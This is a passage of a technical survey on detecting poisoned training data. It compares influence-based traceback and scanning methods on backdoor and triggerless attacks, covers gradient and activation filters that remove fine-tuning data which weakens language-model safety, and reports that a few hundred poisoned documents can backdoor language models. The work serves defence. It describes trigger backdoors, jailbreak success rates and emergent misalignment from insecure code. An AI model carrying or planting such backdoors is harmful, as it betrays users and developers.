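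Even with both changes, most of the flagged images are clean. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the method flags about 2,800 images, of which 496 are poisoned. It wrongly flags roughly one in 21 clean images, compared with one in 1,800 for clustering and elimination on the same type of attack, though that test used a different network and ten times as much poison. Δ-Influence is therefore suited to cleaning a dataset and retraining, but much less suited to accusing anyone of poisoning it. Its low recall on Witches' Brew matters less than it seems, because a removal test showed that the attack did not depend on the images it missed.

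### Using several observed failures

A backdoor usually causes many failures, and each one can help the defender rule out more clean images. Li and colleagues ran their method on one, five and ten failed inputs and kept only the training images flagged for all of them. The tests used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Failed inputs | BadNets, precision | BadNets, recall | Frequency trigger, precision | Frequency trigger, recall |
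|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 100% | 25.8% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 100% | 27.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 100% | 28.7% | 99.3% |

With BadNets, using five failures instead of one cut the number of clean images flagged from about 890 to about 430, and adding another five made almost no difference. With the frequency trigger, precision rose by less than three points in total. The clean images still flagged presumably support the target label on almost any input, so more failures of the same kind cannot rule them out.

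Flagging only the training examples that influenced every failure is also risky. If one of the ten failures was an ordinary error or came from a different attack, the poison might not have influenced it, and the defender would clear the poisoned examples. A triggerless attack such as Witches' Brew causes only one failure, so the defender has no others to compare it with.

A defender who has found one poisoned training image can start the trace there, but starting from a failed input can work better. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, starting from the failed input found 19.4% of the poison and stopped the attack. Starting from a poisoned image found 8.4%, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, both starting points worked. Li and colleagues suggest that poison examples depend less on one another than the failure depends on all of them together.

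Δ-Influence assumes that poison caused the failure. It lacks an equivalent of the first elimination pass, which can rule out the training data as the cause, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot trace attacks that act only at test time. The threshold is also a weakness because they chose it by comparing detection results on a validation set, which requires some examples already known to be poison.

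### How accurate influence estimates have become

Both GAS and Δ-Influence compensate for the faults of rough estimates. Since 2025, it has also been possible to compute the influence function exactly for some deep networks. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight *w*ᵢ, where 1 means that the example is in the training set and 0 means that it is not. The output on the failed input, *f*, then depends on the whole list of weights, and its derivative with respect to *w*ᵢ is the exact influence of example *i*. For a set *S* of examples, the predicted effect of removing them is

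change in f ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples in S.

To find these derivatives, MAGIC works backwards through the training run, starting with how the final model weights affect the output. At each step, it reloads the model and the batch of data and calculates how each example in the batch affected the output through that step. It then calculates how the weights before that step affected the output, and uses the result for the preceding step. Unlike TracIn, MAGIC accounts for the way an early step changes every later step.

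Researchers test such estimates by removing many random subsets of the data, retraining each time, and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. They score the match by rank correlation, where 1 means the method ordered the subsets perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached 0.96 and the best earlier methods reached 0.25. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

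The calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model, and the defender has to repeat it for every failed input. A per-input calculation suits traceback, which often starts from a single failure. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, looked for a way to share the work between many inputs. Exact scores for 500 CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.91 with the results of retraining. When all 500 were estimated together, the correlation fell to 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100. For a small language model, the corresponding correlations were 0.995, 0.39 and 0.55. A defender with only a few failures is better off computing exact scores.

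Unlike GAS, MAGIC requires that training be smooth and that the defender be able to replay the original run exactly. Training is smooth if a small change in the data weights does not make the derivative jump, and many standard training procedures must be adjusted to meet this condition. The replay must use the same starting model weights and the same order of data.

Long training runs are a further obstacle. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch and applied MAGIC to the whole run. The backward signal grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth kept the scores representable, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, indistinguishable from chance. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlation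 was between 0.86 and 0.99 for the larger of two models, but a window covers only the data used in those steps, and poison could be anywhere in the run.

Lee and colleagues also found that scores hardly correlate between runs on the same data with different random seeds. A defender who has lost the original run therefore cannot simply train a similar model and trace the failure in that.

None of these accuracy tests used poisoned data, and good results on random subsets may not carry over to removing the poison. Removing a random 1% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set takes out only about five of the 500 planted planes, and the effect of that is much easier to predict than the effect of removing all 500. MAGIC's accuracy also falls as the share of removed data grows. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.78 on CIFAR-10 with 5% removed.

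Exact scores also don't solve the redundancy problem that led Shan and colleagues to test training examples in groups. If 499 planted planes teach the backdoor as well as 500, the exact influence of each one is close to zero.

An exact score can thus measure the wrong quantity. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence methods often disagree because they measure different things. TracIn and GAS follow the effect of training steps, whereas the influence function estimates where the weights would settle after a small change in the data. They compared such measures on a simple image classifier for which they could compute each one accurately. The ranking of training examples by the effect of one extra training step had almost no correlation with the ranking by where the weights would settle.

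If GAS and MAGIC rank the training data differently, neither is necessarily wrong. In traceback, the defender needs to find the group of examples that the failure depends on, and scores for single examples don't directly identify that group. The defender can check a flagged group by retraining without it and running the failed input again.

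## Attribution when no failure has been observed

Influence methods need an output to explain, but it does not have to be a known failure. A defender can compute influences for inputs that an attacker might have targeted, or for examples of behaviour the model should avoid. Whether a method works more like scanning or traceback depends on what the defender has to start from.

| Starting point | What the method looks for in the training set | What it can miss |
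|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Examples that differ from the rest in some assumed way | Poison that violates the assumption |
| Inputs that may be targets | An unusually influential group behind the model's answer to one of them | Attacks on inputs that are not on the list |
| A kind of behaviour to avoid | Examples that would push a model towards it | Poison that teaches any other behaviour |
| An observed failure | The examples responsible for it | Poison that played no part in that failure |

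### Searching for the attacked input

Hammoudeh and Lowd developed FIT, a framework for identifying targets, for cases where no failure has been observed. They reason that an ordinary prediction gets weak support from many training examples and strong support from very few. An attacker who can add only a small amount of poison needs each poisoned example to have a large effect, so an attacked input should have unusually many highly influential training examples.

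The defender first chooses a set of candidate inputs. FIT then works as follows:

1. For each candidate, use GAS to score every training example's influence on the model's answer.
2. Convert each score *v*ᵢ into an anomaly score, σᵢ = (vᵢ − median) / Q, where *Q* measures the typical spread of the scores.
3. Take the κ-th largest anomaly score as the candidate's overall score.
4. Rank the candidates by this overall score and treat the highest as the likely target.
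5. Delete the training examples with the most anomalous influence on that target and retrain, repeating this until the model changes its answer.

Step 2 uses the same anomaly score that decides which examples to delete after a known failure. Because step 3 takes the κ-th largest score, an input ranks highly only if at least κ training examples have unusually high influence on it. An attack with fewer than κ poison examples is therefore much harder to detect. Hammoudeh and Lowd set κ to 10 for three of their attacks and 2 for the fourth.

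They tested FIT on the same four attacks as GAS. The table again gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which this time measures how highly the attacked inputs rank among the candidates. The scores are averages over the variants of each attack.

| Attack | Attacked inputs | Other inputs | FIT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 10 | 220 | 0.98 |
| Image backdoor | 35 | 250 | 0.95 |
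| Triggerless, text | 1 | 125 | 0.98 |
| Triggerless, images | 1 | 450 | above 0.8 |

In the triggerless image attack, the true target ranked first among 451 candidates about three-quarters of the time. Simpler rankings, based on the model's confidence or an input's distance from the training data, did much worse on most attacks. The best of them averaged 0.75 on the image backdoor. When the attacker designed triggerless image poison to have low GAS scores, FIT's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, though limited memory again restricted the attacker.

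Finding one attacked input can be enough to disable a backdoor for most others. After Hammoudeh and Lowd used a single attacked input to clean the training data, the speech backdoor's success rate across all attacked inputs fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

In all these tests, however, the candidates included at least one attacked input. An ordinary held-out test set contains no triggers, so running FIT on it before deployment would not reveal a backdoor. FIT is better suited to a deployed model, because the defender can run it on the inputs that users send. For a triggerless attack, the candidates must include the attacker's chosen target or a very similar input. For example, the operator of a spam filter could check emails from companies whose competitors might want them blocked.

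A ranking has a top candidate even when there is no attack. If the model's answer to that candidate is correct, the last step would delete good data until the answer became wrong. An attacker could plant examples to trigger such deletions. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much the method may delete before a person investigates.

### Starting from a kind of behaviour

Developers often know what they don't want a language model to do, even if they can't guess which inputs an attacker would choose. They can collect examples of unsafe responses and look for training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the unsafe responses. The gradients can come from an existing model, so developers can use attribution to filter a dataset before training on it.

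*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety training. Such data often looks harmless, so content filters have trouble detecting it. It is not poison in the usual sense, because nobody planted it.

Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores a compressed gradient for each example. In each layer it uses, random projections reduce the gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix, which the method then approximates as the product of two vectors, *u* and *v*. This leaves 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example *x* and an unsafe response *t* is

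s(x, t) = Σₗ (uₗ(x) · uₗ(t)) (vₗ(x) · vₗ(t)),

where the sum runs over the layers. This equals the inner product of the two compressed gradients, so the score resembles TracIn with a single checkpoint. SimpleLoRIF omits the influence function's correction for curvature because it only needs to rank examples. To save time, it also uses only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model.

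Reddy and colleagues applied SimpleLoRIF to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. Computing the compressed gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. They grouped 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset into clusters and scored each training example by its average similarity to the responses in the nearest cluster. They then removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, and named the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

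To test the filter, they fine-tuned several models on different versions of the data and then tried to jailbreak them (make them comply with harmful requests). The table shows the success rate of GCG, a standard attack that adds a computer-optimised string of text to each request. The judge in the fourth column is a language model that rated the safety of each example's content.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | SafeTulu |
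|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 22% across the three small models. That figure is relative. For Qwen, the success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu lowered the success rate by three to seven points against a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. The models' scores on tests of general ability, coding, mathematics and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

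For the smaller Llama model, GCG's success rate fell steadily as the filter removed up to 20% of the data, but when it removed 40%, the rate rose to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering. The filter may have removed too many examples that teach the model to refuse. Even at 20%, it removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets that deal largely with harmful requests, including some refusals.

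### What the insecure-code experiment measured

Reddy and colleagues first tested SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may also give malicious advice unrelated to programming.

The researchers gave non-coding questions to two models that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and kept the clearly misaligned responses. They then compared the gradients of these responses with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random insecure example scores above a random secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

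| Model used for the gradients | Before insecure-code fine-tuning | After insecure-code fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The higher figures are traceback results, because both the responses and the gradients came from models that already misbehaved. The connection between the insecure code and the misbehavior appeared in the gradients only after the model had learned it, so a developer who had filtered the data with the original Mistral model would have ranked the insecure code slightly below the secure code.

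The result also depends on which model supplies the gradients. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients to trace Mistral's harmful responses, the AUC fell to 0.247. SafeTulu did not have this problem, because gradients from one small Qwen model produced a dataset that helped models from three families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general misbehaviour is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model and its stage of training.

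### Filtering by activations

A behaviour filter can use activations instead of gradients, which avoids the backward pass through the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They subtract the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers, which gives a direction *v* that represents compliance. They then score each training example by

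(h(y′) − h(y)) · v,

where *y′* is the response in the dataset, *y* is the response the model would have given by itself, and *h* is the average activation over a response's tokens in one chosen layer. A high score means that training on the example would probably make the model more compliant. To avoid generating a response to every prompt, the method approximates *h(y)* with the activation at the prompt's last token.

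Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% from samples of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to direct requests. Before any fine-tuning, it did so 11.0% of the time.

| Fine-tuning dataset | No filter | Earlier gradient filter | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 61.8% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Dolly | 80.5% | 71.5% | 47.0% |

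DataShield helped considerably, but the model was still much less safe than before fine-tuning. DataShield also did better than the earlier gradient filter, but that filter used only the first ten tokens of each response, so the comparison does not show that activations are better than gradients in general. SimpleLoRIF, which uses the whole example, also did better than that filter. SimpleLoRIF and DataShield were tested on different data and against different attacks, so the results do not show which works better.

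The two kinds of filter are also related mathematically. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures each training example's influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil", rather than on one output. It shows that simple activation-based scores approximate this influence, perform about as well, and run more than ten times faster. In one test, a model fine-tuned on a full insecure-code dataset had an "evil" score of about 1%, compared with about 10% for a model fine-tuned on only the most influential subset.

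*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports less encouraging results from tests of language-model judges, activation methods and gradient methods on a range of behaviours. For most behaviours, none of the methods did better than removing data at random. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of the general assistant-like behaviours, which suggests that many different examples can teach the same habit. The filters did work when the researchers mixed data that cause emergent misalignment into harmless data, and the language-model judge did best.

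### Backdoors that a behaviour filter misses

A behaviour filter cannot be relied on to find a backdoor whose behaviour nobody specified. For example, an attacker might teach a coding assistant to recommend a particular software package whenever a request mentions a certain company. Because the poisoned responses are polite and useful, they may not resemble any of the unsafe responses the defender collected. The filter could keep all the poison while removing thousands of harmless examples.

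A defender could in principle list every error a classifier can make, because a model with ten classes can confuse one class with another in only 90 ways. A language model can misbehave in far too many ways to list, and some, such as a biased recommendation, look harmless in any single response.

Attribution may fail even when the right behaviour is specified. In the insecure-code experiment, gradients from the original models were of little use even though the harmful responses were known. SafeTulu provides no direct evidence about backdoors, because Reddy and colleagues planted none in Tulu 3 and built the filter with only one set of unsafe responses.

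If a new concern arises, a developer who has kept the compressed gradients can search the dataset again by processing only the new examples of bad behaviour. Reddy and colleagues suggest using this to look for data that encourage sycophancy, or to trace an attack after it has happened.

### Using red-teaming to find failures

Developers can look for failures before users encounter them. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, usually before its release. Any failure they find gives the defender a starting point for traceback while there is still time to remove the responsible data and retrain.

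In a simple form of this, the researchers in the insecure-code experiment asked the fine-tuned models questions until they had a set of harmful responses to trace. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* shows how the process can extend to repairing the model. While being trained on preferences between pairs of responses, the language model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes, simple detectors that read the model's activations, to find the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

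A defender can also produce failures to trace by adding a pattern recovered through trigger inversion to clean inputs. But many of the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found may not come from any identifiable training examples, and a jailbreak that relies on an optimised string may exploit a weakness that did not come from any small subset of the training data. The defender should therefore check whether poison is a plausible cause before deleting any data. Shan and colleagues' first elimination pass makes this check for classifiers, but they did not test it on language models.

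Red-teaming is much less likely to expose a backdoor than misbehaviour that appears in response to ordinary questions. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testers who never try the right one will see the model behave normally.

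## Scanning and traceback tested on the same poisoned data

Finding out whether a scan would have found the poison that traceback found requires running both on the same poisoned data, because separate experiments use different attacks, datasets and poisoning rates. Two groups have done this. Shan and colleagues compared clustering and elimination with four scanning methods. Li and colleagues compared Δ-Influence with five other detection methods, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. Each group tested a traceback method it had developed, chose the attacks and set up the competing methods.

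### Backdoors at high poisoning rates

Shan and colleagues tested two scans on backdoors. They ran the first, spectral signatures, in the usual way but after the attack. For the second, they used Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, to recover the trigger. They then searched the training set and flagged examples whose activations were close to those the recovered trigger produced.

Each cell gives precision, then recall.

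| Attack | Dataset | Clustering and elimination | Spectral signatures | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% / 98.9% | 95.3% / 92.4% | 98.7% / 96.6% |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 99.1% / 99.1% | 96.0% / 93.7% | 91.1% / 97.2% |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 99.8% / 99.9% | 93.1% / 89.8% | 94.8% / 97.4% |
| Physical backdoor | Wenger Face | 99.5% / 97.1% | 43.2% / 67.4% | 0% / 0% |
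| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 99.2% / 98.2% | 2.1% / 15.1% | 0% / 0% |

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found about 4,620 of the 5,000 poison images and wrongly flagged about 230 clean ones, while traceback wrongly flagged about 25. The roughly 380 poison images that spectral signatures missed could still be enough to create a backdoor. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, a one-pixel backdoor worked 74% of the time with only 250 poison images.

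The ImageNet and VGGFace results are less impressive than they look for all three methods. Each attack has a single target label, and an ImageNet class has about 1,280 images. If 10% of the whole dataset is poison, as Shan and colleagues state, then about 128,000 poison images share a label with fewer than 1,300 genuine ones. A defender who knew the wrong label from the failed prediction could get 99% precision and 100% recall by flagging every image with that label. Doing the same would give over 99% precision on VGGFace, but only about 50% on CIFAR-10.

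Traceback's advantage is clearest on the physical and malware backdoors. In the face dataset, spectral signatures flagged about 119 images, including 51 of the 76 poisoned ones. Roughly half of the target class was poisoned, so flagging the entire class would have been more precise and caught every poisoned image. On the malware data, spectral signatures flagged about 43,000 files, including about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones. If half the files in the dataset are harmless, picking at random from those labelled harmless would be about as precise. Neural Cleanse found no trigger in either case.

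These failures were predictable, because earlier researchers had reported that both scans miss the physical backdoor and that spectral signatures misses the malware backdoor. Shan and colleagues included attacks with no known effective defence, so their results show that traceback can work where these scans fail, but not how often scans fail in general. They also did not test SPECTRE, which had outperformed spectral signatures on several backdoors.

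Shan and colleagues also tested traceback on TaCT, another attack that is hard to scan for. Its trigger works only on certain kinds of image, and its designers found that this makes the representations of poison and clean examples inseparable. TaCT reduced the precision and recall of traceback by less than 4%. Shan and colleagues attribute this small drop to their use of gradients, which they say still separated poison from clean examples. But within a class, those gradients carry much the same information as representations, so the test against the failed input may explain more of the result.

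### Clean-label poison without a trigger

For triggerless attacks, Shan and colleagues used two scans designed for clean-label poison. Deep k-NN flags an example if most of its nearest neighbours in representation space have a different label. The L2-norm method flags examples far from the centre of their class. Each cell again gives precision, then recall.

| Attack | Dataset | Clustering and elimination | Deep k-NN | L2-norm |
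|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% / 96.8% | 36.1% / 74.3% | 34.5% / 78.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% / 97.4% | 57.9% / 79.6% | 53.4% / 72.4% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% / 96.8% | 49.3% / 53.9% | 52.1% / 42.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% / 97.9% | 53.5% / 47.2% | 51.3% / 44.3% |

Shan and colleagues are too harsh in describing the two scans as performing about as well as random guessing. Bullseye Polytope used only five poison images on CIFAR-10, so a randomly chosen image would be poison one time in 10,000. Deep k-NN typically found three or four of the five while flagging about seven clean images. A developer could delete all the flagged images and lose almost no clean data, but this evidence is too weak to justify accusing a supplier.

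The scans' cut-offs may also have been set using the true amount of poison. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, deep k-NN flagged about 550 images when 500 were poison. Against BadNets, spectral signatures flagged about 4,850 when 5,000 were poison. A real defender would have to guess the amount and would probably set a much less accurate cut-off. Shan and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs.

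### Lower poisoning rates

Li and colleagues poisoned much less of the data, 1% of CIFAR-10 in each attack and 0.25% of CIFAR-100 in most. Low poisoning rates make high precision harder to achieve, as can be seen in the number of images each method had to flag.

For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged about 22,500 images, or 45% of the training set, including nearly all of the 500 poisoned ones. A defender would flag roughly as many by taking the smaller cluster in every class, poisoned or not. Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800 images, including all 500 poisoned ones. Deleting the flagged images would leave about 27,500 images after activation clustering and 46,200 after Δ-Influence.

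The table converts the precision and recall of Δ-Influence into approximate numbers of images for all six tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and attack | Poison images | Poison images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 500 | 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 97 | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 500 | 496 | 2,300 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 125 | 4,200 |
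| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 78 | 3,600 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 350 | 339 | 600 |

After Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, attack success was below 5% in all six tests. Activation clustering and EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the influence function, each achieved this in three of the six. EK-FAC is a traceback method, so starting from an observed failure did not guarantee a better result than scanning.

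Li and colleagues did not test clustering and elimination, the method of Shan and colleagues. The closest comparison is the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, which both groups tested with 500 poison images. Clustering and elimination reached 99.7% precision and 96.8% recall, while Δ-Influence reached 3.3% and 19.4%. This suggests that clustering and elimination is considerably more accurate, but the experiments used different networks and may have used poison of different strength.

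### Why the results for spectral signatures disagree

Spectral signatures found most of the BadNets poison in the tests by Shan and colleagues, but did poorly in those by Li and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, spectral signatures wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the clean images. Suppose it kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms:

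| Poison images among 50,000 | Poison images found | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,620 | 228 | 95% |
| 500 | 462 | 251 | 65% |
| 125 | 116 | 252 | 31% |

Precision would fall from 95% to 31%, and in practice recall may fall too.

However, the poisoning rate cannot explain everything. When 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, about half of the target class is poison. Tamang found that spectral signatures did barely better than chance under those conditions, whereas Shan and colleagues report more than 90% precision and recall.

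The choice of cut-off could account for much of the rest. The original rule removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poison images, so a defender who assumes the correct number can't exceed 67% precision, even in the target class. Shan and colleagues report 95.3%, so they must have used a different cut-off. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, with 350 poison images, the original rule would remove 525 images per class, more than the 500 in an ordinary class.

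Other researchers chose different cut-offs. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), which tests attacks on code-completion models, discarding the highest-scoring 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poison for every attack but one. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) removed a fixed 15% of the data. With that cut-off, spectral signatures was the best of the existing defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

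Scanning results also depend on the dataset and the attack. In *PiDAn* (2022), spectral signatures removed less than half of the poison on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB. Shan and colleagues report 93.7% recall on ImageNet, but at a poisoning rate that left hardly any clean images in the target class. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) tested triggers spread across an image's frequencies, at a poisoning rate of 0.4%. Spectral signatures could not separate the poison on any of three networks, and activation clustering also failed.

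Tran and colleagues expected a strong signal because the attacks they studied change an example's label. Clean-label poison does not, which may explain the very low recall on malware. But Khaddaj and colleagues found that spectral signatures stopped some clean-label attacks and had almost no effect on dirty-label ones, so whether an attack changes labels does not reliably predict the result either. These experiments differ in several ways, and they do not show how much each difference matters.

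### When high recall does not stop the attack

Recall counts every poison image equally, but some matter far more to the attack than others. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poison images. Li and colleagues found that removing those 97 and retraining stopped the attack, while removing only the 403 missed images and retraining left the attack fully effective.

A method that found exactly those 403 images would have a recall of 80.6%, more than four times that of Δ-Influence, but it would not help repair the model. This attack requires the poison images' gradients to closely match the target's, and probably only some of them did. Shan and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with the physical backdoor, where the few poison images that traceback missed contributed less to the attack than randomly chosen ones.

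A defender who wants to repair a model should therefore judge a method by whether the attack still works after retraining. Recall matters more when the aim is to identify suppliers.

### Contributors and unequal classes

Jia and colleagues ran a related comparison in federated learning, testing how well their traceback method and FLDetector identify malicious contributors. FLDetector works during training, checking whether the changes each contributor sends to the model are consistent from round to round. Twenty of the 100 contributors were malicious. They added a trigger to copies of their own training images and gave the copies a false label.

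| Method | CIFAR-10: malicious found | CIFAR-10: honest flagged | MNIST: malicious found | MNIST: honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector, during training | 3 of 20 | 43 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 3 of 80 |
| Clustering and elimination, after a failure | 20 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| Jia and colleagues, after a failure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

FLDetector performs poorly against this kind of attack because a contributor who poisons only the data can still follow the training procedure correctly and send consistent changes. Contributors' data also differ naturally, which makes honest contributors look suspicious. Clustering and elimination found all the malicious contributors but also flagged ten honest ones, even though Jia and colleagues gave it access to everyone's training data, which a server in federated learning would not normally have.

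Those false alarms are related to the ones that clustering and elimination produced in ordinary training when classes differed in size. A method based on GAS scores had the same weakness in that test. Both methods found all of the roughly 2,040 poison images but also flagged about 3,500 clean ones each, or 19%. The GAS result may partly reflect the rule for turning scores into flags, which Jia and colleagues supplied themselves.

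Jia and colleagues' method, which also measures influence on a second input, flagged 0.8% of clean images when that input was random noise and 0.2% when it was a real image from the target class. Like the other two groups, they were testing a traceback method they had designed. They did not run spectral signatures or activation clustering on the unbalanced images, so the experiment does not show whether scanning would have produced fewer false alarms.

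### What each approach caught

The table gives the share of the poison that each approach found in the comparisons by Shan and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. It leaves out scans that have no comparable figure. The traceback figures apply only after somebody has noticed a failure caused by the poison.

| Attack | Scanning | Traceback |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets and Trojan | 90–97% at a 10% poisoning rate | 97% to nearly 100%, with many false alarms for Δ-Influence |
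| Frequency trigger | Nearly all on CIFAR-10, by flagging 45% of the images | All, by flagging 8–9% of the images |
| Physical backdoor | 67% with spectral signatures, none with Neural Cleanse | 97% |
| Malware backdoor | 15% with spectral signatures, none with Neural Cleanse | 98% |
| Triggerless attacks | 43–80%, with about half or more of the flags usually wrong | 97–98% with clustering and elimination; 19–62% with Δ-Influence, which still stopped the attacks |

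## Scanning and traceback in language model training

All the direct comparisons of scanning and traceback used classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed set. Both approaches rely on those labels. The scanning methods spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a second group of examples under one label, while the traceback method, called clustering and elimination, tracks the model's confidence in one wrong label.

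Text generation has no class labels. During training, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, so a scan cannot divide the data into classes and has to search the whole dataset at once. A failure might be a dangerous instruction, a false fact or a biased recommendation in an otherwise good answer, and the defender has to decide which part of the output to trace. The datasets are also far larger than CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

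### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

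The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

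The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic's account of the study, each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They considered the text noticeably degraded if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

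With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. The attack failed at every model size when only 100 were used. The attacker did not need more poisoned documents for the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded.

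These results cover only simple backdoors. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive later safety training, and they describe earlier evidence on this question as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

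### What such a small share means for a scan

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of each model's training text, and how far apart poisoned and clean examples would have to be to satisfy the separation lemma for spectral signatures. If poisoned and clean documents have the same average length, as assumed here, the poison makes up the same share of documents as of tokens. As before, σ² is the largest variance within either group.

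| Model | Training tokens | Share of poison | Gap the lemma requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 1 in 29,000 (0.0035%) | 414σ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 1 in 95,000 | 756σ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 in 333,000 | 1,414σ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 in 619,000 (0.00016%) | 1,927σ |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the lemma requires a gap of 24σ. The method can work with a smaller gap, but a poisoned group this small adds almost nothing to the variance of the whole dataset. Clustering into two groups has much the same problem, because any ordinary division in the data, such as between prose and program code, would be far larger than the division between clean text and poison.

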